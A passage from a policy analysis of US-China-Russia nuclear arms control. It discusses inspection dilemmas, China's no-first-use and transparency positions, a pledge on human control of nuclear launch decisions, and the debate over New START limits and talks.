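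To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let *R* be 10, *G* 40 and *k* 1. If a secret build-up has a one in ten chance of success per period, *L* is about 22 per cent. If that chance doubles to one in five, *L* rises to about 63 per cent. Suppose also that any detection rate above 50 per cent would expose the inspected state to attack, so *H* is 50 per cent. The two governments can then make a deal at the lower chance of success but not at the higher one, even though neither has become more hostile.

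Weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods need closer inspection, which raises *L*. *H* is lower in closed societies and at sites where a government keeps other secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less under a cap. In the basic model only one side can arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

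### How the theory fits the historical record

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods by examining what officials in each believed about monitoring and its dangers. Between 1990 and 2003 the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so American officials doubted that their own intelligence would detect cheating. But the Iraqi office that concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices even though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

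Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Governments could convert civilian aircraft and call up conscripts much faster, and checking limits on air forces and armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

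The Cold War evidence comes from two pairs of negotiations. Talks on an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which are small and mobile. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after American negotiators worked out a narrower method. Inspectors would have access to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

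These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries, which makes them important cases but doesn't show that the danger of inspection caused that share of arming. The INF case is also weaker evidence because Coe and Vaynman judge the danger by what officials believed, and Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous in the same years that they became keener on a treaty. Leaders who want an agreement have a reason to play down its risks, so wanting the treaty may have partly caused their change of mind. The evidence shows that the dilemma is real and common, but not that it decides every negotiation.

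A cap on Chinese and American warheads would probably be hard to agree on. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside them or in storage, so verifying a cap would require inspectors. China has long used secrecy to protect its smaller force, and an inspector who learned where its mobile missiles are hidden would have information useful for a first strike.

A limit on launchers would be less difficult, as SALT I suggests. ECFR raises the possibility of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the number in New START. It cites Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. ECFR considers such a limit far more ambitious than launch notices and warns that it could become unstable without formal verification. The concern is reasonable because satellites are much better at finding silos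 than missiles on trucks. Still, Coe and Vaynman's theory does not rule out every limit.

### A launch notice and a warhead cap compared

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss launch notices, but their reasoning also explains why a notice is easier to agree on than a cap. A state gains almost nothing by skipping a notice, so *G* in the second inequality is close to zero and the condition holds even without monitoring. In practice, foreign satellites would detect the launch within minutes. Neither side needs inspectors, so neither has to expose its forces.

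| | Launch notice | Cap on deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must reveal | Roughly when and where it will fire a missile that others will see anyway | How many warheads it has deployed and where, with inspectors at its bases |
| What each side gives up | The option of testing without warning | Warheads above the limit, or the freedom to build them |
| What cheating would gain | A few minutes of surprise | Hidden warheads that could matter in a war |
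| Who must approve it in the United States | Usually the president alone | Two-thirds of the Senate, if it is a treaty |

The last row covers only the United States because the Communist Party leadership would decide either question in China. Advance notice of a missile launch also carries some risk. It gives a rival time to move ships and aircraft into position to record the flight, and the recordings may reveal something about how the missile performs, though much less than a tour of a missile base would.

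A crisis line is easy for a similar reason, since each government chooses what to say on it. The human control pledge is different because neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. They could still make it in Lima because *G* is low while neither is known to want a machine that decides on nuclear use. If one of their militaries came to see an advantage in such a machine, *G* would rise and an unverified promise would be much less reassuring.

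### The price of Senate approval

The two-thirds rule means a president usually needs votes from the other party to ratify a treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that how hard those votes are to get depends on the president's reputation. In their model, the president knows whether the foreign government is likely to keep its word, but most senators do not. A dovish president, who would rather spend less on the military in any case, might want a treaty even with a government likely to cheat, so senators have reason to doubt a dove's assurances.

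An endorsement from a hawkish senator who specialises in defence can settle those doubts. Kreps and her co-authors find that it can do so even when everyone knows the president obtained it with a concession on another issue. They call the cost of such concessions the ratification premium, which is usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

The study compares two pairs of treaties with Moscow. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for theirs. Jimmy Carter nearly secured SALT II by promising more defence spending, but a series of crises hardened views of the Soviet Union and made the concessions needed for approval too great. Barack Obama won approval for New START in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the US nuclear arsenal. Voters played little part, and in a Pew survey shortly before the New START vote, 83 per cent of Americans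 said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

Supporters of narrow measures can argue from this that a launch notice needs no Senate vote, and so no concessions to win one, while a cap might lead to new weapons in exchange for limits on old ones. But the sample is small, and the pattern makes the argument weaker for Trump than it was for Biden, since Republican presidents have conceded less to win ratification. With Trump in office, the Senate is a less convincing reason to avoid a treaty than the problem of inspections. A later president can also drop an arrangement as easily as it was adopted if the Senate never approved it.

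### AI as a way into nuclear talks

Perry World House has begun a project on measures that address AI and nuclear weapons together. Its premise is that governments may find it easier to agree on issues that involve both than on other issues in either field. Concern about military AI and AI safety has created diplomatic momentum, and stalled efforts to reduce nuclear risk could "piggyback" on it.

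Each subject is difficult by itself. Nuclear talks soon run into the unequal size of the two arsenals. Coe and Vaynman's problem is especially acute for limits on AI, because the same technology has civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception*, an academic study of technology and international cooperation, links dual-use technology to a tension between detecting violations and protecting secrets. To verify limits on AI, inspectors might have to examine commercial laboratories as well as military ones. Lonergan adds that neither power knows how much military advantage AI will bring, which makes both reluctant to accept limits.

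A measure confined to AI in nuclear forces can avoid much of this. It does not require the two governments to count warheads or slow their AI companies, and both would lose from a nuclear war that began with a software error. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing them. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, and diplomats could refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified military programmes.

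The record since 2024 gives this argument some support. The Lima statement came while China was refusing arms control talks, so addressing AI did allow the two countries to agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons. But American and Chinese leaders have since handled the two subjects separately, most recently in Shenzhen, and the momentum on AI has not carried over into nuclear diplomacy.

In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that secrecy explains why states mostly control weapons that somebody already has and seldom those that somebody might build later. A country with a lead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but when every country does this, none can tell who is ahead or by how much. By the time the leading country learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use.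 Early limits therefore appeal only to unusually far-sighted leaders who suspect that their advantage will be brief. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, two little-known cases (weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems) and data on early agreements since 1850. Perry World House cites his later article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on a related obstacle, which is that states want to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology.

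Trump's worry in September 2026 that guardrails might weaken the American lead fits this pattern. Canfil's argument applies less to a pledge or an incident channel, because neither restricts what a leading country may develop. It also gives a reason to start with talks. If uncertainty about a rival's progress delays limits, regular exchanges could reduce that uncertainty. However, an American government that learned its lead was large might become less willing to accept limits.

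Perry World House argues that an agreement can be useful even though AI is changing quickly, because the pace at which militaries can absorb AI matters more than the pace at which companies improve it. An armed force has to fit a new tool into its training, doctrine and routines before gaining much from it, which takes years. An agreement reached now could therefore shape how nuclear forces adopt AI while their practices are still unsettled.

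Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, are less confident about timing. They argue that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules, partly through decisions about whether and how to release advanced models. Both views can be right, because a commercial model can become dangerous as soon as a company releases it, long before any military builds it into a warning system. Slow absorption is a good reason to think a rule about nuclear command would stay relevant for years, but it is a weaker defence of an incident channel, which would have to deal with newly released models. It also does not answer Canfil's point about secrecy, since a military can change its command network slowly and still hide the change from its rival.

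## What Beijing wants from nuclear talks

China's government wants the United States to rule out using nuclear weapons first, stop building missile defences and cut its arsenal deeply before anyone asks China to limit its own. It cares less about launch notices and crisis lines. The fullest official statement of this position is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. It was China's first white paper on the subject since 2005, as Rust notes in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025).

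### From no first use to secrecy

The Chinese argument begins with no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first. China made the promise on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and says that it applies at any time and under any circumstances. A state that keeps such a promise must accept that an enemy may strike first, so its weapons can deter an attack only if enough of them would survive one. The number that matters is how many warheads could still reach the attacker:

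*W* = *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of warheads before the attack, *s* is the share that survives and can still be launched, and *d* is the share of those that the attacker's missile defences stop. In a hypothetical case, a state has 600 warheads, a fifth survive, and the attacker has no defences, so the state can retaliate with 120. If the attacker learns enough about the weapons' locations to halve the number that survive, 60 remain. If it then builds defences that stop half of those, 30 get through. Under the same conditions, a state with 3,700 warheads could still get 185 through.

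A smaller force loses more from openness because its mobile missiles survive mainly by being hard to find. This is the Chinese side of the inspection trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the white paper, the government says that each state should decide for itself what to reveal, and that openness about intentions and policies is the most useful kind at present. It counts its no-first-use policy as its main act of transparency. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, its diplomats said that nuclear states should explore transparency voluntarily and "without compromising their national security" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)*, 2026).

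The argument for secrecy is strong for mobile missiles and weaker for much else. Foreign analysts found China's three new silo fields in commercial satellite pictures, so their locations are no longer secret, though China still hides which silos hold missiles. A rival also cannot check a statement of intentions. *Peering Behind China’s Nuclear “Great Wall of Secrecy”*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warns that Chinese secrecy could lead to miscalculation in a crisis.

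### The demand that the largest arsenals shrink first

China says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. It wants them to make "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and says the other nuclear states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". This position follows from the same reasoning about survival. If the United States had fewer warheads, it would have fewer to aim at Chinese missiles, more of those missiles would survive, and China could more safely be open about them. A freeze at today's numbers would permanently leave China with the smaller arsenal.

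Chinese officials repeated the demand throughout 2026. On 3 February the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the nuclear capabilities of China, the United States and Russia were "completely on different scales", as Zhang reports in *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'* (2026). Later that month his colleague Mao Ning said China's forces were "not in the same league", according to Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026). On 16 October, after Trump spoke of denuclearisation talks with Russia and China, Mao answered that the United States should first meet its own responsibility for nuclear disarmament, as the state broadcaster CRI reported in Korean in *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026).

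That same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make drastic reductions, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Xi left this condition out of his remarks in Shenzhen only five weeks later. The short gap makes it less likely that the omission marked a new policy.

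China's condition is reasonable as a claim about fairness, but China has not said how deep the cuts must be, so it can always say that the others have not done enough. If the United States gave up the 2,000 weapons that Trump says Beijing mentioned to him, it would keep about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China but far fewer than Russia's 4,400. No American president is likely to accept that unless Russia cuts too.

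### Wu Riqiang's account of Chinese distrust

The need for secrecy explains why China resists caps and inspections, but not why it has also been reluctant to discuss launch notices and other measures that would reveal little. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers a historical explanation for this reluctance in *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), an article in the journal *International Security*. He summarises it in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), an essay for the website Lawfare.

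Washington and Moscow set up their notices and hotlines during the Cold War because each feared that the other, fearing an attack itself, might strike first. China's leaders instead saw themselves as the weaker side facing blackmail, which called for a stronger force. They decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. They also faced American threats in two crises over Taiwan and Soviet threats during a border conflict in 1969.

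Chinese leaders saw arms control as an attempt to stop China from getting a nuclear weapon. In 1963, before China had tested one, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried and failed to bring it into a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Later proposals convinced Chinese officials that the superpowers would finish their own testing and then restrict everyone else's. By the time China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu argues that the treaty locked China's programme at a low technical level, particularly in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones. In its white paper, the Chinese government cites its small number of tests as proof of restraint.

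Wu says China learned from this history to build its ability to retaliate before considering reassurance. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to regard avoiding nuclear risks as a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. They still doubt this, despite the new silos and submarines, because they expect American weapons and defences to improve.

Wu wants the tradition to change, with China giving more weight to reassurance as its forces grow. In his earlier work, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he argued that regular talks and openness about modernisation had helped Washington and Moscow avoid miscalculation. He recommends that the United States show restraint in its own programmes and accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side can escape retaliation. He also regrets that the Pentagon stopped supporting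 Track 1.5 dialogues in 2019. These unofficial meetings between officials and outside experts had given officers of China's missile force a chance to learn how foreigners discuss nuclear weapons.

Wu is a scholar who does not speak for the Chinese government, but his account fits the record better than the official one. If Beijing objected only to unequal cuts, it would have had little reason to refuse a formal agreement on launch notices with Washington after signing one with Moscow.

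### A treaty on no first use

Beijing's own preferred first step is a treaty in which the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China circulated a draft in January 1994, and later that year it exchanged no-first-use promises with Russia. The current version is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Under its draft elements:

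- no party would use nuclear weapons first against another "at any time and under any circumstances"
- the parties would support an early treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons
- the treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations
- a party could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests

China would also accept a political statement to the same effect. In Geneva in February 2026, its ambassador, Shen Jian, said that if the United States doubted such promises, the nuclear states could negotiate a legally binding text (*Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, 2026).

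The promise would be valuable if every party believed it, because a leader who did not expect a first strike would have more reason to treat a warning as a false alarm and less reason to launch quickly. But making the promise legally binding would not make it easier to check. The same missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation, and the draft elements include no inspections and no limits on where or how states deploy their weapons. They also do not require advance notice of withdrawal, whereas the NPT requires three months. ECFR notes that critics have called the idea unenforceable and potentially counterproductive.

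The second criticism is largely about allies. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is known as extended deterrence. It has never ruled out using those weapons first if an ally is losing a conventional war. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy for its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review but judged the risk unacceptable, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. The Trump administration has shown no more interest in such a policy. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a war between great powers, according to Perry World House. He was not speaking about the Chinese proposal, but a government that wants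 such options is unlikely to renounce using them first.

An ally that lost this guarantee might decide to build its own bomb. That would be bad for China, whose diplomats spent much of 2026 warning that Japan might acquire nuclear weapons. Yet the white paper opposes extended deterrence altogether, so Beijing is asking Washington to weaken one of the main reasons Japan has not built nuclear weapons. Chinese officials would reply that the alliances create the danger. Either way, the treaty is a much larger request than its short text suggests. According to an analysis on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, Beijing can offer it at no risk, since Washington will refuse and then take the blame for the lack of progress.

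### Suspicion of American safety proposals

In the white paper, the government says it opposes the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. Shen made the same complaint in Geneva. Both accuse "a certain country", almost certainly the United States, of strengthening its alliances and placing intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific.

The complaint probably reflects a worry that safety rules would make it easier for American forces to operate close to China, although neither text states this explicitly. For example, a procedure for avoiding collisions between American surveillance aircraft and Chinese aircraft near China's coast would protect both crews. But fear of a collision may also help keep the American flights further away or less frequent, and a good procedure would reduce that fear. The Chinese government says it prefers "crisis prevention",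 which in this example would mean ending the flights. The United States will probably continue them anyway, though, and refusing the procedure would then leave Chinese crews in danger too.

Missile defence is a more concrete obstacle. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. In January 2025 Trump announced the programme now called Golden Dome, which is meant to protect the country from missile attack, partly with weapons in space. Golden Dome would raise *d* in the formula above. A shield that a full Russian attack would overwhelm might still stop much of what China could fire after losing most of its missiles. In the white paper, China urges the United States to stop developing and deploying global missile defences, while describing its own missile defence work as purely defensive. Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese delegation in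 the 2023 talks, named Golden Dome again at the NPT conference in April 2026.

Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer, connects the programme to risk reduction in an article for the South China Morning Post, which appeared in Russian as *Атака на одного — атака на всех* (2026). He supports a launch notification agreement with the United States, but argues that notices work only if both sides use them to avoid false alarms. In his view, that understanding would collapse if Washington built a system of weapons in orbit that could use a notice to shoot the missile down.

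The objection would be stronger if Golden Dome were close to working. Zhou himself doubts that it can work, because Iranian missiles and drones have repeatedly got through American and Israeli defences. China still has a reason to prepare for it, since missiles and warheads ordered now must remain useful for decades. That is a good argument against a long-term cap on Chinese warheads but a poor one against announcing tests, because China could stop sending notices if the defences ever became effective.

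### Why China accepted the human control sentence

Given all this distrust, Xi's endorsement in Lima of the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons is surprising. The simplest explanation is that he gave up very little by endorsing it. According to the white paper, command of China's nuclear forces is highly centralised and units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi leads the armed forces. A leadership so concerned with its own control would have little wish to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The sentence also required no inspections and applied equally to both countries.

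There is also some evidence of real concern about AI. Zhou writes that the thought of AI agents manipulating nuclear command systems makes the blood run cold. He proposes that the three powers ban algorithms that launch nuclear strikes on their own, limit AI to a supporting role in assessing threats, and agree on standards for protecting nuclear command networks against cyberattack. His second and third proposals go beyond the Lima sentence, so he evidently sees the subject as more than public relations.

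Official texts are more general. The white paper says that military AI "must remain under human control at all times", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. In June 2026 Shen told a United Nations meeting that military use of AI was an irreversible trend and that responsible use mattered for everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China also wants a leading role in writing international AI rules, and such statements help with that whether or not its generals are worried. The evidence therefore better supports the explanation that China gives up little by taking this position, though it does not rule out genuine concern.

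### Why China joined the three-way dialogue

China's agreement in Shenzhen to a dialogue on nuclear risks looks like a sharper reversal. In April 2026, Sun had dismissed an American proposal for a "multilateral nuclear arms control and strategic stability dialogue" as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and said "China has no interest" in such attempts (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026).

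Washington had proposed talks that included arms control, but in Shenzhen the leaders agreed to discuss only risk reduction and non-proliferation. China could accept that without giving up its demand that others cut their arsenals first. Beijing still made a concession by agreeing to bilateral talks, because it had preferred to discuss nuclear risk among all five recognised nuclear states, including Britain and France, which also have small arsenals.

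Beijing's desire for status helps to explain why it made that concession. Three days before the summit, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it pioneering (*毛宁：中俄美元首深圳会晤具有开创性意义*, 2026). In his published remarks, Xi called China, Russia and the United States the main victors of the Second World War. In the Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026), Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the summit as constructive coordination among major powers. *Shenzhen summit*, a commentary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, observes that Xi secured a role in a discussion that Washington and Moscow had long dominated, while leaving China free to decide how far to go. The desire for status accounts well for the setting and the ceremony, but it doesn't indicate whether Chinese officials will say anything useful once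 the talks begin.

Others think Beijing is stalling. Feng's Newsweek analysis, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, argues that China uses the promise of dialogue and the threat to walk out to win changes in American policy. China's suspension of talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan fits that pattern. The Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* predicts that China will not join real arms control talks until it has about 1,780 warheads ready for use, as many as the United States and Russia each have. As evidence of China's intentions, it cites a 50 per cent rise in the country's uranium enrichment since the start of 2025, far beyond what its power stations need.

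Enrichment on that scale suggests that China plans to keep expanding its arsenal, but it does little to explain why China agreed to talk. The stockpile grew fastest in the years when Beijing was avoiding nuclear talks, so Beijing hardly needs a dialogue to gain time. Portal Obronny identifies a more plausible benefit, which is that China can avoid awkward questions. Talks confined to risk reduction can leave out the American accusation that China held a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and signs that China has resumed making highly enriched uranium for weapons.

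A fifth explanation, better relations, deserves more attention than these accounts give it. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise the political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* likewise lists keeping nuclear matters tied to the wider relationship as one of Beijing's standing positions. By November 2026 Trump and Xi had a trade truce and were holding their third meeting of the year. Better relations explain the timing of the talks, which neither the small burden on China nor the desire for status can explain alone. This explanation also implies that China would end the dialogue if relations worsened, as it did in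 2024.

### Whether the build-up still fits the doctrine

All of these Chinese arguments assume that China keeps only the "minimum level" of nuclear forces that its security requires. Several outside scholars doubt that it still does. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), a review essay for the China Books Review, Zhao writes of a "myth of China's nuclear restraint" that hides the dangers of a fast-growing arsenal. His 2024 report had already considered political motives for the build-up, beyond military need. If China's leaders want a large arsenal because they believe it will make Washington treat them with more respect, American restraint on missile defence would not be enough to stop the build-up. The Heritage Foundation goes further and concludes that the growth "suggests the doctrine has changed".

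Growth alone cannot show whether China still wants only a minimum deterrent. In the invented example above, a state with 600 warheads could at first retaliate with 120. After its rival improved its targeting and defences, the state would need 2,400 warheads to retaliate with the same number. A government could therefore quadruple its arsenal and sincerely call the result a minimum, so the word is of little use to foreign planners. China has never published a figure that would let anyone test such a claim.

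A better reason for doubt is that China may use its new silos for an early warning counterstrike, launching before any incoming warhead has exploded. Chinese officers could regard this as retaliation, consistent with the promise in the white paper to strike "only after being attacked". But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it had not. China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles gave the pledge some physical support, which would be lost if its force relied on quick launch.

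This makes no first use a weaker substitute for risk reduction than Beijing suggests, because a promise about intentions cannot correct a faulty sensor. It also gives China its own new reason to want notices and crisis lines, much as Wu hopes. Zhao supports that conclusion with a different argument in his most recent paper, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), which is that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy on either side. If he is right, American planners may be reading too clear a purpose into the Chinese build-up, and Chinese planners may be making the same mistake about Golden Dome.

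## The objections that narrow steps do too little or reward a rival

Critics object to narrow measures for opposite reasons. Some think statements and talks have replaced limits while arsenals grow, and they want governments to negotiate limits first. Others think talks give China status and time, and they want the United States to strengthen its nuclear forces first. The Cold War, South Asia and the meetings of the five recognised nuclear states offer some evidence on both groups' claims about what small steps lead to.

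### The case for limits first

In the Arms Control Association's December 2026 editorial, Daryl Kimball argues for limits and calls the Shenzhen promise of a dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient". He also says it is not new. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010. The sentence about nuclear war repeated in Shenzhen comes from their January 2022 statement, which also named "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". The Shenzhen declaration leaves out that goal.

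Kimball wants all five governments to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to pledge not to load more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Washington and Moscow would meanwhile resume sustained talks on a successor to New START. He presents the freeze as a way to improve conditions for negotiating verifiable cuts. The freeze is therefore also a preliminary step, but it would restrict weapons.

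He describes the major nuclear powers as racing to improve their arsenals and in some cases expand them. SIPRI's figures broadly support him. According to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. That total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. SIPRI put military stockpiles at 9,745 warheads, up from 9,614 a year earlier. China accounted for only about 20 of the additional 131.

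It is harder to show that talks have replaced limits. That would require evidence that governments had a real chance to agree on limits and passed it up because talking was easier. Kimball's best example of a missed chance is Putin's offer to keep to the New START ceilings.

### Putin's offer and Trump's answer

Putin made his one-year offer on 22 September 2025, on condition that the United States also kept to the limits and avoided steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials" (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2026). Moscow might have invoked this condition against Golden Dome, which it regards as an attempt to shift the strategic balance, according to a Reuters report in *Od Nixonovej éry po Trumpa*, an article in the Slovak newspaper Pravda.

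Trump at first called Putin's offer to extend New START a good idea. In January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that a better one should replace it. After it lapsed, he wrote on social media that "Rather than extend" a badly negotiated deal, American experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin’s offer to extend New START nuclear treaty*.

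Kimball is therefore right in substance that Trump turned Putin down. The association's fact sheet records no American response after the first friendly remark, which is also correct if a response means a diplomatic reply. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the White House never sent one. Trump's post did not quite address Putin's offer. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and Putin had proposed a looser arrangement in which each side would voluntarily observe the treaty's numerical limits.

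Secretary of State Marco Rubio and his subordinate Thomas DiNanno later explained the decision. According to Kommersant, they gave these reasons:

- The treaty counted strategic weapons but not shorter-range tactical ones, of which experts think Russia has about 1,800 and the United States about 200.
- Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and, they said, had violated the treaty before that.
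- Any future agreement had to include China.

The first reason is a good argument for a broader treaty but a weak one against a one-year pause, which would not have widened the tactical gap. The second is stronger, because without inspections neither side could have fully verified the other's voluntary promise. The third probably mattered most. According to Pravda, some American politicians had urged Trump to refuse so that the United States could enlarge its arsenal in response to China's. None of the reasons concerned hotlines, launch notices or pledges about AI. Trump rejected the offer nine months before the Shenzhen dialogue existed, so the dialogue cannot have displaced the offer.

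The refusal could still do harm. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that without mutual constraints the United States and Russia could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. She is estimating their capacity, not forecasting a buildup. A former senior American official told Reuters that he expected only a modest increase if Trump ordered one.

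Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, supports arms control but assigns much of the responsibility to Moscow and Beijing instead of blaming Trump. He describes New START after Russia's suspension as a "hollow shell". He wants a new binding treaty between Washington and Moscow that would provide for inspections and information sharing but set no numerical limits on weapons. Such a treaty would be much harder to extend to China, because inspections are what Beijing has most reason to fear.

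### A shared ceiling of 700 launchers

ECFR bases its voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three states on Jeffrey Lewis's estimate that China would stay below that number. Beijing might accept this limit more readily than Kimball's freeze, because an equal ceiling would let China deploy more weapons and give it the same formal status as the other two states.

Lewis's point also makes such a promise easier to check. Satellites cannot show whether a closed silo holds a missile, but if China has fewer than 700 launchers in total, loaded and empty, analysts would only have to count them. Missiles on trucks would still be hard to find. This shortcut might not work for the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, New START separately capped all launchers, deployed or not, to stop either side from quickly expanding its deployed force. A promise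 about deployed launchers alone would lack that protection.

A bigger weakness is that one missile can carry several warheads. For example, 700 launchers carry 700 warheads with one on each, but 2,100 with three on each. New START therefore capped warheads separately. Under a launcher limit alone, Washington and Moscow could still load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which is the quickest way to make the increase that Knox describes. China could also pass 1,000 warheads without breaking its promise. Kimball's pledge against adding warheads would prohibit both increases, but checking compliance would require inspectors.

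The 700 limit would thus restrain future growth more than present forces. It would still be worth having, since China has never accepted a numerical limit on its arsenal and even a generous one would set a precedent. But it depends on the United States being willing to stay below a ceiling that Trump has just declined to keep with Russia.

### The case for deterrence first

Many Americans who opposed keeping the ceilings think the United States needs more deployed weapons now that it faces two large nuclear rivals. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress called facing both rivals an existential challenge and said the country must be ready to fight Russia and China at the same time. According to Pravda's summary of its report, the commission recommended preparing to put some or all stored warheads back on missiles. That could also mean returning about 30 B-52 bombers to nuclear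 missions.

Part of this argument rests on damage limitation, the aim of destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can be used or intercepting them in flight. Its supporters reason that an enemy facing clear American superiority in long-range weapons would not dare to answer a limited American nuclear strike, so a regional war would be less likely to grow into a general one. The aim requires many warheads. Assigning two to each of 300 Chinese silos, whether or not the silos held missiles, would take 600, nearly two-fifths of the deployed warheads New START allowed the United States, before counting any target in Russia.

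Elbridge Colby gave the official view at a US Strategic Command conference in Omaha on 5 August 2026, calling nuclear modernisation "the single most important initiative for the American military" (U.S. Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). He said the country needed secure second-strike forces and a credible guarantee for its allies. He also said the administration would not carry out another broad nuclear posture review, because it already knew its direction and had to concentrate on execution. Instead, it was revising its employment guidance, the instructions commanders follow when planning how they would use nuclear weapons.

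Colby does not share the objection to talks, though. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports him saying that easing the pressures among three nuclear powers through respectful dialogue was "totally consistent with being strong". Defense Daily's *Colby*, a trade press report, reports that he also told the conference the United States must pursue arms control while keeping a credible deterrent, and that he thought talks with China were realistic.

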